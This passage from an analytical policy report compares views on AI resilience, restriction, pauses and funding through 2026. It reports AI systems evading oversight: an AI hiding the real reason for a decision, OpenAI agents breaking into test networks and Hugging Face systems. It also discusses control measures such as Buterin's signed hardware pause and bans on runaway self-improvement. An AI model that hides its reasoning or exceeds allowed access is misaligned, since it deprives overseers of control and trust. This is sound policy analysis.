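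AI can also teach. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes an experiment in which people practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while AI showed them an expert's movements. In the final test without guidance, they did better than a control group on six key measures. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study used past records of only six doctors. Both studies are about narrow techniques, and neither can show whether a trainee who relies on AI learns when to distrust it.

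### Entry-level jobs

People learn much of their trade at work, often by doing the simple tasks that employers automate first. If employers train fewer beginners, they may not notice any harm for years, because their senior staff learned the work before AI. A law firm that hires no trainees in 2026 saves money immediately but runs short of experienced lawyers in the 2030s.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how merely expecting AI to replace workers could have the same effect, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". Suppose a student needs seven years to become a radiologist and another five years of higher pay to make the training worthwhile. If the student expects AI to take over the job in ten years, it makes sense to choose another career. If most students do the same, hospitals will be short of radiologists in ten years and will have to rely on AI even if it isn't good enough.

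Forecasts that AI will replace human experts can be badly wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Almost a decade later, American hospitals were still struggling to recruit enough radiologists. If medical schools had taken his advice, the shortage would have been much worse.

Companies have little reason to correct this on their own. A firm that trains beginners pays for it, and a competitor can hire them away once they are useful. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and meet labour standards for people, but not for software. The public training programmes that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would help, but a course on using AI can't replace several years of doing the work. To give beginners that experience, a government would have to subsidise trainee posts, which is close to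 what Kulveit and colleagues propose. Both camps could support this, even though the optimists expect the trainees to go on to supervise AI and the structural-risk theorists fear that nobody will need them.

### What keeps a supervisor in the job

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, backed by regulation, to keep people in control. Suppose an insurer's AI decides 100,000 claims a year. Each wrong decision costs the insurer $500 to correct and costs the customer another $2,000. A team of supervisors costs $400,000 a year and catches 80% of the mistakes.

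| AI's error rate | Mistakes the team catches | Saving for the insurer | Saving if it also has to cover customers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | $800,000 | $4 million |
| 0.5% | 400 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| 0.1% | 80 | $40,000 | $200,000 |

At a 2% error rate, the team pays for itself, and the insurer will keep it without any law. At 0.5%, the insurer will keep the team only if the law makes the insurer compensate customers in full. At 0.1%, the team costs more than all the harm it prevents. A government could still require the team, but would need a reason other than accuracy, such as the value of having people who understand the decisions and can object to them.

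The insurer could have staff check one claim in ten. This would cost about $40,000 and show whether the AI was getting worse, which is roughly the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Competition probably wouldn't force the insurer to drop these checks. But the insurer would need only a tenth as many supervisors. They would have less bargaining power than the old team, and fewer people would learn how to judge a claim.

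Supervisors can even make results worse. In a trial Sánchez describes, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to the AI model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. This was only one trial and may not reflect what happens with real patients, but GPT-4 is now an old model. If the result holds up in hospitals, diagnosis will look more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and hospitals that give doctors the final say will have to justify that policy to patients whom the doctors misdiagnose.

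Buterin's preference for tools faces the same pressure. If agents make harmful mistakes, liability gives users a good reason to choose tools that wait for approval. Once agents make fewer mistakes than their users, liability gives users a reason to let agents act without approval, because a user who overrules the agent is more likely to end up in court.

### Supervisors who cannot follow the work

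A person who still supervises an AI may not be in control of it. If the AI gets 0.1% of claims wrong, someone who reviews 50 claims a day sees one mistake every 20 working days on average. Such long runs of correct answers tempt the reviewer to stop reading. Rehn describes people who let AI write more and more of their work until their job is to click "approve" on systems they no longer understand. They look resilient from outside because the work still gets done.

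AI literacy probably isn't enough to prevent this. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy. Even a doctor who knows that AI makes mistakes needs medical knowledge, and time to use it, to recognize which advice is wrong.

Still, people often control work that they don't understand. Most homeowners don't understand their wiring, but they can tell whether the lights work, get an independent inspection and hire another electrician. To keep this kind of control, people need to see the results fairly soon, have someone trustworthy to judge them, and be able to switch. A company can supervise an AI system that schedules deliveries this way. It's harder for a school system to supervise an AI that designs its curriculum, because the results take decades to appear and parents can't easily compare them with anything.

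In software, people can sometimes check the result without following the work. With formal verification, a computer proves that a program meets its specification, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that programmers already use this for code written by AI. But somebody still has to get the specification right. A program could be proven to pay every claim that fits a formula even though the formula leaves out people who care for a sick relative. A supervisor who notices the omission and can change the formula has more control than one who reads every line of code but can't change anything.

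Where nobody can write such a specification, Kulveit and colleagues' demand for understandable outputs becomes more important. A clear explanation isn't enough to show that people understand a decision, since an AI system could leave out the real reason for it. A better test would be to change some facts in a case and ask supervisors to predict the system's decision. If they predict no better than people who haven't read the explanation, it hasn't helped them. Companies would have to give up methods that work well but that nobody can explain, so this requirement would need legal backing too.

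### Whether delegates preserve influence

An AI delegate is meant to solve the problem of speed. If 10,000 tenants each had a delegate, the delegates could negotiate rents and repairs overnight with the landlord's AI. Most tenants have never had anyone to argue for them, so they would gain a lot. The delegates could also organise a rent strike, which is very hard for 10,000 people to do by themselves.

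But the landlord gives in to a rent strike because he needs the rent. If an AI company offered him twice as much for the buildings, the delegates could argue just as well and still get much less. Delegates help people use the bargaining power they have from their work, money, property and votes. They can't replace that power once it is gone, so they would be most useful while people still have much of it.

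An AI delegate may also replace its owner's judgement, because it has to guess what the owner wants in cases they have never discussed. Citizens who leave every decision to a delegate may stop forming opinions, or never learn to.

Buterin's proposed method for dividing money between public projects suggests a partial remedy. Each juror gets a small random sample of questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and can think about them for a long time. Anyone can submit an AI model to answer all the questions. The final answers come from the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers. Buterin compares the AI models to an engine and the people to a steering wheel.

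Owners could check their delegates in a similar way. Suppose a delegate makes 1,000 decisions a year, and its owner decides 20 of them, chosen at random, before seeing what the delegate would do. The owner has an 88% chance of finding at least one disagreement if the delegate goes against the owner's judgement 10% of the time, but only an 18% chance if it does so 1% of the time.

A 1% bias hardly matters to one person, but it could decide an election if one company supplied delegates to millions of voters and the bias always favoured the same party. An independent body could detect the bias by pooling the checks, since a million owners would produce 20 million comparisons a year. But it would find only disagreements between owners and their delegates, so it would miss the bias if owners had come to take their opinions from their delegates.

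## What each camp would restrict if resilience fell short

Defences, backups and training programmes take years to put in place, and society may not have that long. Each camp has therefore discussed what it would restrict if preparation weren't enough. Depending on the camp, that could be who has powerful AI, how much computing power anyone can use, or what AI may own and decide.

### The case against nonproliferation

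Narayanan and Kapoor would restrict the least. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight releases as nonproliferation. They think no government could enforce such measures for long, because many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods, the cost of training a leading model is insignificant to a rich company or a state, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. Like Toner, they expect falling training costs to make inspection impractical.

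Nonproliferation would also leave the market to a few companies. That would make shared weaknesses more likely and give only the companies' own researchers the deep access that safety research needs. Everyone would depend on a single barrier, which would fail for everybody at once if a thief copied a model's weights or someone found a much cheaper way to train one. By then, the barrier would have drawn attention away from other defences for years.

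Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on principle that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government can pay for virus monitoring whatever its voters think about superintelligence, but it can hardly justify a licensing rule for AI research to voters who consider superintelligence a fantasy. They don't think a cost-benefit calculation can justify such a rule either, because estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary by orders of magnitude and aren't based on comparable past events or a precise model.

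These arguments are weaker where a single escape would be disastrous. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that if future AI is superintelligent, it might be necessary to limit it to a few actors whom governments can monitor. Their point about cheap training also applies less to limits on the most advanced systems, for the reasons Toner gives. And their principle doesn't clearly favour inaction, since people who think superintelligence could kill them can reasonably refuse to bear that risk.

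### What makes an intervention extraordinary

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he agreed with them about jobs, since unemployment was below 5% and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that seemed vulnerable. But he disagreed with them about danger, because he thought AI's development of abilities that its makers don't foresee justified stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

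In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it has three features:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of expected harm that nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
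- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Hashim and colleagues think the Trump administration was in effect operating an approval system by December, and that system has all three features.

Narayanan and Kapoor give historical examples of restrictions that now look excessive. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the encryption rules, and encryption made online banking possible. Nuclear nonproliferation has been easier to enforce, because weapons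 need enriched uranium, but it has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments had to build the nuclear regime only once, whereas new digital technologies with dangerous uses will keep arriving, so Narayanan and Kapoor fear a permanent expansion of state power over what people may build, publish and research.

They do accept some restrictions. They call American export controls on chips modest and say reasonable people can disagree about them. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on their scale, and they think it could give defenders more time. But they expect such measures to gain a few months at most, and would use those months to build resilience.

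Their test suits misuse better than loss of control. A developer is at most indirectly responsible when a criminal misuses its model, but a company that automates its own research is directly responsible if the resulting system escapes. Restricting that company beforehand would be more like ordinary safety regulation of a chemical plant. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably ask anyone who wants extraordinary powers to say where those powers would stop.

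### Buterin's liability rules and hardware pause

In *d/acc*, Buterin takes up the criticism he found most compelling: if AI matches people within three years and becomes superintelligent within another three, nobody has time to build enough defences, so someone must also slow down the dangerous work. He distrusts many ways of doing this. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for only $6 million. Safety laws also tend to exempt the military, which worries him most.

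He would start with his liability rules, which need no cost threshold. He describes liability as a kind of tax on developers' control of their models. A developer could either give up control of a model or keep control and use part of it for public purposes.

Liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent damage that would be more than they can pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 billion builds a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $500 million. It has reason to spend up to $500 million on prevention, when society would want it to spend up to $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would help if any insurer could cover such a sum.

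Buterin's fallback is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of working on the problem as if in wartime could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. In one version, manufacturers would put a secure chip into all industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. To keep running, the hardware would need a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so nobody could keep an army's computers running without keeping everyone else's running.

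The hardware needs all three signatures, so any one of the bodies can start a pause by refusing to sign. Suppose each has a 60% chance of refusing in a real emergency, and a 5% chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, such as a political dispute.

| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance of a pause in a real emergency | Chance per year of an unjustified pause |
|---|---|---|
| All three (Buterin's version) | 94% | 14% |
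| Any two | 65% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 22% | 0.01% |

These invented figures depend on the bodies deciding independently, which they might not do under pressure. Buterin's rule makes sense for someone who worries much more about missing an emergency than about a false alarm.

The scheme only partly fits a programme of decentralisation. It treats every country alike, unlike export controls, which Buterin thinks assume that our side can be trusted and the other can't. The three bodies also couldn't choose who could use AI, or for what, so they would have much less power than a licensing office. But they would still be the kind of central authority that Buterin distrusts, and each could threaten to switch off most of the world's AI to get what it wanted.

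A pause would also be a deliberate common-mode failure. It would stop a hospital's prescription checker and network-security AI, unless they ran on consumer hardware, while criminals could keep using small open-weight models at home. Governments would be very reluctant to order a pause if society couldn't function without AI for a year. People who want the option of a pause therefore have a strong reason to support the ordinary resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as keeping hospitals able to treat patients without AI.

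The mechanism would also have to be in place years before anyone needed it. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip from January 2027 carries the mechanism, switching those chips off would not cut computing power by 90% until about April 2030, or by 99% until about August 2033. Retiring or modifying old chips would bring those dates forward. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because he expects laptops to be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do today.

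### Limits on what AI may own and decide

Kulveit and colleagues would see little use in a two-year pause unless people used it to change the incentives to replace humans with AI. They would instead limit AI's role in society, however well the systems worked, through their proposed rules on oversight, autonomy, ownership and market participation. If AI systems can't own property, for example, the profits of a fully automated company must still go to some person or public body. A progressive tax on revenue from AI would give people part of the proceeds and pay for the subsidies for human work.

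Narayanan and Kapoor might support some of these limits. Their 2025 essay says that governments can and must regulate AI when people start using it in new, highly consequential ways. It cites the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, and which led to new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. These protect the market, but trading resumes with as many algorithms as before. A limit meant to preserve human influence would also have to apply during normal trading.

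The limits are stopgaps because each one means giving up something useful to preserve human influence, and that loss grows as AI improves. A company could avoid the loss by naming a human owner for its AI's assets and having that person sign whatever the AI recommends.

The limits also need international coordination. If one country taxes AI revenue at 30% and another at 5%, a company with $1 billion in AI revenue saves $250 million a year by moving. The first country could instead tax AI sales to its own residents, wherever the seller is based. Companies could then no longer avoid the tax by moving, but the country's exporters would still pay more for AI than their foreign competitors.

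### A negotiated slowdown

The AI Futures Project, which belongs to none of the three camps, has described in detail how countries might coordinate. *AI 2040*, published in 2026, presents its recommendation as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

They would mainly restrict recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI designs a better successor without people. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company hasn't reached that point, but it could come sooner than most institutions expect.

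Daniel Kokotajlo explained the four principles of the plan, known as Plan A, in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments would buy time by banning runaway self-improvement. Companies would publish their research, or, as Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*, "everything but the model weights". AI would spread widely enough for other companies and countries to catch up. The arrangement would also stay reversible, so if it collapsed, everyone would return to roughly where they were before.

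Buterin's pause doesn't provide for such a collapse. Chips would keep accumulating during a pause, so if the stock doubled every year, a race that resumed after two years would start with four times the computing power. Under Plan A, governments would destroy the data centres built since the deal. The post *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause can leave the world worse off, because it also uses up political support and any lead over competitors. Its author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing.

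Plan A also addresses some of the objections to nonproliferation. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies, and a secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones. If these estimates are right, governments could enforce a limit on the pace of the most advanced work. The objection about market concentration mostly doesn't apply either, because the plan is designed to let more companies catch up.

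Kulveit and colleagues would find Plan A much less attractive. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and a citizens' dividend supports everyone else. The planners rely on transparency and competition between many AI companies to prevent abuses of power. But most people would have lost the bargaining power that comes from work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make that problem worse. The plan could therefore prevent an AI takeover and still cause much of the disempowerment they fear.

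The planners aren't very confident either. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it did.

### The 2025 forecasts and the events of 2026

The optimists and the AI 2027 team's November 2025 joint statement in Asterisk included forecasts as well as policies. They defined strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply, and thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. They expected AI to speed up research until strong AGI arrived, but not dramatically, because the parts it couldn't do would hold up the rest.

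The forecast about discovery already looks wrong. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, describes it as part of a run of proofs by AI. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Pointing out that a person took part, or that mathematics isn't science, is not a very convincing defence of the forecast, especially since OpenAI's models formed hypotheses and ran experiments unaided when they broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. The forecast may last longer in fields such as medicine, where trials can take years to show whether an idea works.

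The employment forecast has held so far, judging by the figures Thompson cited in May. The forecast about the speed of research is harder to judge. On 5 November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report on progress at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and that the report appeared about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock-market flotation.

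The report greatly changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from it that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which roughly means that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement.

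Other evidence points to slower progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. Benchmark extrapolations predicted tasks 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The AI 2027 scenario predicted tasks more than 110 times as long as those at either company. This counts against forecasts that AI will soon do years of work alone. It doesn't rule out METR's estimate, because AI that is reliable only on short tasks can still speed up research if people give it thousands of them.

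### What would change each camp's mind

The joint statement quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan (2026) made a similar exception in his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement.

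He didn't think one was close. In a September note, Narayanan discussed an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's research work AI can do. The share at the highest level of automation was still zero. He predicts that AI will take over any task people can specify, and that people will keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people enough points at which to exercise control. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate what seems to be the same chart and project a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027.

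Narayanan may be right that a bottleneck will remain, but progress could still be very fast if only a small share of the work requires people. Suppose the work that only people can do takes up a tenth of the time a research project takes today. If AI did the rest almost instantly, a decade of research would take about a year.

Narayanan's note also contains the normal-technology camp's clearest statement of what it might restrict. He thinks fully closed-loop self-improvement, with no people in the process, could upset the balance between human and AI control. He considers it a more important and tractable target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power, superintelligence or harm. Such a restriction would be close to the AI Futures Project's ban on runaway self-improvement, although Narayanan doubts that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because he thinks the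 bottlenecks lie outside AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November, the day Lifland and colleagues called for a pause. They accept that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly, but their view of diffusion hasn't changed, and they argue that resilience "must become central". They also plan to measure progress towards AI self-improvement by giving agents long, open-ended research projects. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The events of 2026 have led them to study self-improvement more closely, but not to endorse a pause.

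The arrival of fully self-improving AI would be a poor trigger for changing course because it would come so late. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on the day a company built such a system, most of the bill's measures wouldn't apply for another 18 months. If AI then advanced at only twice its earlier pace, it would make three years' worth of progress in that time. An earlier trigger would be more useful, such as expert reviewers starting to accept papers written by AI agents.

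Buterin proposes using his pause if there are warning signs that nearly superintelligent AI is starting to do things that risk catastrophic damage. He sets no measurable threshold, and the decision to install the mechanism would have to come years before those signs.

Kulveit and colleagues care about the speed of AI research mainly because it determines how much time people have. A lasting fall in labour's share of income would strengthen their case for strict limits even if self-improvement never happened. The best evidence against their view would be a society in which AI did most of the work and people could still change what companies and governments did.

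Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 in April 2025 to 2030 by that November. The team then moved its forecasts earlier again in response to the METR report. If companies still prefer human researchers at the end of 2027, the team's most urgent prediction will have been wrong, and the case for an immediate pause will be weaker.

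## Who pays for resilience and what the money covers

Hospitals will need backups whether or not governments restrict AI, and somebody has to pay for them. Budgets are a good test of what the shared agenda contains in practice because funders, unlike essayists, have to choose between a vaccine laboratory, a spare computer system and a survey of who makes decisions.

### The OpenAI Foundation's programme

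The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, launched an AI Resilience programme in June 2026. The programme's head, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants (Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*). The money is for four areas. In biology, the Foundation wants protections that work against any germ, such as early detection, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. In cybersecurity, it plans to help organisations that can't afford to defend themselves as quickly as large companies can. In model safety, it would support independent evaluators and research into making AI act as people intend. For young people, it is starting with research on how AI affects their learning, development and relationships. A separate programme covers jobs and the economy.

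Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity. Fire burned down cities until societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Electricity killed workers and bystanders until there were insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing laboratories and a common electrical code. He concedes that resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, while societies have only years to build resilience to AI.

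The history of electricity shows how large that difference is. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, was founded in 1894, 12 years after Edison opened his first central power station, and the National Electrical Code followed in 1897. On the same timetable, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI would get its equivalents in about 2034 and 2037. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same power station to argue that society will have time to adapt. The comparison suits sudden harm better than gradual loss, because a house fire is easy to see.

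The Foundation's own spending is slow by this standard. By December 2025 it had committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience without saying how quickly it would pay this out (Euronews, 2025). It has since approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) on the Chinese news site 金融界. At that rate it would need almost 17 years to approve $25 billion in grants.

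Zaremba promised to publish the resilience grants soon, but on 1 October his June essay was still the latest news on the subject on the OpenAI Foundation's home page. The grants the foundation has announced since June are mostly for other purposes. They include more than $125 million for medical and biological datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for 163 American non-profits that provide community services, arts or local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The foundation has also joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a $50 million programme to help cities improve public services with AI.

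### Other public and private money

OpenAI, as distinct from the Foundation, has promised a much larger sum. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September, commits $1 billion to help defenders of essential services with training, technical support and subsidised access to its cybersecurity models. OpenAI made the pledge while under scrutiny over a July test in which one of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026)).

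The British government's plan of 24 October allocates £621 million to named AI programmes, of which £415 million goes to security (EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026)). The largest security item is £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. A vulnerability centre gets £70 million and a National Cyber Shield gets £60 million. The remaining £120 million of security money is extra funding for the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release (Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

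The institute also studies how AI affects society, including how it persuades people. In 2024 the institute offered £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", meaning research on protecting the infrastructure and institutions that use AI. This is close to what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation. It isn't clear how much of the new £120 million will go to this kind of work.

Money under the d/acc label is harder to count than the British funding, and there is no comparable total, because investors rarely publish what they put into each start-up. Buterin has paid for open-source work against airborne disease through a fund called Balvi, and the start-up investor Entrepreneur First has run a programme called def/acc for founders of defensive-technology companies. Searching by label also misses relevant funders such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has supported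 biosecurity and AI safety for about a decade.

### Where the money goes

The smallest programme comes closest to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues. In August OpenAI chose 14 policy projects from more than 400 applications and gave them a total of $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in model credits (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). One will study how national-security staff can preserve meaningful human control of AI. Another will test whether AI can help assess how well South Korea's National Assembly oversees the government. Three others look at ownership of productive assets, the distribution of gains from AI, and how AI could change the mix of tax revenue from labour income, profits and other sources.

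| Programme | Amount | Main purpose | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI Resilience | Over $130 million | Defensive technology and institutions | How much each of the four areas gets |
| OpenAI, Daybreak | $1 billion | Defensive technology | How much is discounts on OpenAI's own products |
| UK biosecurity and cyber programmes | £295 million | Defensive technology | How much pays for public staff and expertise |
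| UK AI Security Institute, extra funding | £120 million | Institutions | How much goes to testing models and how much to studying society |
| OpenAI and Rockefeller foundations, city services | $50 million | Institutions | Whether AI supports city staff or replaces them |
| OpenAI Foundation, community non-profits | $50 million | Human capacity | How much goes to journalism |
| OpenAI, policy projects | $1 million, plus credits | Institutions | How much each project gets |

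Defensive technology gets about 84% of the money, or 60% if Daybreak is excluded. Both figures leave out the Foundation's $130 million, which can't yet be divided among the categories. The shares are rough because the programmes run for different periods and some fit more than one category. Work on model safety is also hard to place, since Bernardi and colleagues don't count changes to the model as adaptation.

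None of these programmes is mainly for redundancy, and some could reduce it. If thousands of hospitals and water companies defend themselves with subsidised OpenAI models, the risk of common-mode failure grows. The British laboratory's plans include up to £200 million in technology credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity* (2026), so it may come to depend on two suppliers. Credits are also worth less than cash to a recipient who would rather buy something else. The Foundation's community grants avoid this problem because recipients can choose any AI product or none.

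Very little of the money clearly goes to measuring or protecting human influence. If OpenAI divided its $1 million equally among the 14 projects, the two on human control and legislative oversight would get about $140,000 in cash. Adding the three on ownership, distribution and taxes brings this to about $360,000, or 0.02% of the total. The share rises to about 1% if a local press counts as protecting people's influence and a third of the $50 million for community non-profits goes to journalism. The Foundation's jobs programme could raise it further.

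The Foundation wants its model-safety work to "solidify humanity's control of the models we create". "Control" can be misleading, because a model that obeyed OpenAI perfectly would not by itself give a nurse or a voter any more say over it.

Many of the measures Kulveit and colleagues want cost governments little, so low spending doesn't prove that funders have ignored the problem. A rule that keeps a person in charge of a decision, for example, mostly costs the companies that have to follow it. Collecting statistics is cheap too. A team of 20 surveying how hospitals, courts and banks make decisions might cost $4 million a year, about 3% of the Foundation's first resilience grants. Subsidies for human work would be expensive, and none of these programmes is designed to pay for them.

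### Why private actors pay too little

Protection often benefits people who didn't pay for it. Suppose a repair to a widely used piece of software costs $10 million and would save each of 20 companies $2 million. Together they would save $40 million, but no company will pay $10 million to save $2 million, and each would like the others to pay. Mahajan and Trefethen make the same argument for funding medical datasets, which are of great value to everyone but which no single institution has enough incentive to pay for. Buterin's interest in new ways of funding open-source projects is also a response to this problem.

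Businesses may also not invest in protection if they could still suffer through a less careful partner. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a July 2026 paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson recalls this concern from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and expects the same with AI.

Suppose six connected companies each have a 10% chance per year of causing an AI incident that spreads to all of them. An incident costs each company $100 million, and for $8.5 million a year a company can make sure that it never causes one. If none of the others pays, a company that does pay cuts its risk only from 47% to 41%, which saves it $5.9 million a year on average, less than it spent. If the other five have paid, the same spending cuts its risk from 10% to zero and saves $10 million a year on average. Each company is therefore right to wait for the others, even though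 all six would be far better off if they all paid.

A government could require all six to pay, and so could an insurer that covered them all. Fire insurers were among the early backers of Underwriters Laboratories, because they had to pay when bad wiring burned down a building. Jackson thinks insurers may also give companies a reason to manage AI risk, but warns that insurers may struggle to price it. After 2001, many people feared that insurers would stop covering terrorism because that risk was also hard to price.

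### When a developer's foundation chooses the remedy

Since private actors underpay for resilience, the OpenAI Foundation's willingness to spend $25 billion on health and resilience is valuable, but the foundation has an unusual conflict of interest. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI shares worth about $140 billion and rights to shares worth another $27 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A rule that cut the value of the shares it held by 1% would cost it $1.4 billion, more than ten times its first resilience grants. It therefore has a financial reason to prefer air filters and bug-finders to licensing, liability or a pause.

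The programme's priorities are consistent with this worry. None of the four areas is about limiting what developers may build or release, even though Zaremba's own examples include building codes, which restrict builders. But the priorities don't prove bias. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience over restrictions, and they have no such stake in OpenAI. Independent evaluation could also lead to limits if evaluators found a model too dangerous to release.

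Supporters can reply that the work is useful whoever funds it. Masks and repaired hospital networks protect people regardless of who paid for them or why. This argument is convincing where anyone can check the result, but weaker for research on how chatbots affect children or for evaluations of OpenAI's models, because the value of that work depends on people trusting whoever did it. Funders can also skew the overall evidence by choosing which questions get studied, even when each study is sound. For decades the tobacco industry paid for genuine research, much of it on causes of disease other than smoking.

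The Foundation also controls OpenAI, so unlike most donors it could restrain the company directly. In September it added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board. Whether the board ever delays a profitable model on safety grounds would be better evidence of its independence than any number of grants.

Governments could tax AI developers and let an independent body choose the resilience projects, which would keep the industry's money while reducing the conflict of interest. For years, the United States financed oil spill cleanup partly with a tax of a few cents per barrel, which oil companies paid without deciding which beaches to clean.

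### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson offers companies and governments a selfish reason to pay for resilience. Countries compete to develop the most advanced AI, adopt it, use it militarily and dominate the world market, and they must avoid a race to the bottom on safety. He compares these five tasks to a pentathlon and argues that the long-run winner will be whoever gains most from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He expects accidents to be a normal part of life with AI, because people are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complicated and tightly connected.

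In his main example, the runner-up country adopts advanced AI later than the leader but has 5% lower costs from AI incidents. The effect depends on how large those costs are. In this made-up version, AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the leader starts three years earlier.

| Leader's yearly costs | Leader's net gain per year | Runner-up's net gain per year | When the runner-up pulls ahead |
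|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 240 years after it starts |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | About 7 years after it starts |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | It is ahead from the start |

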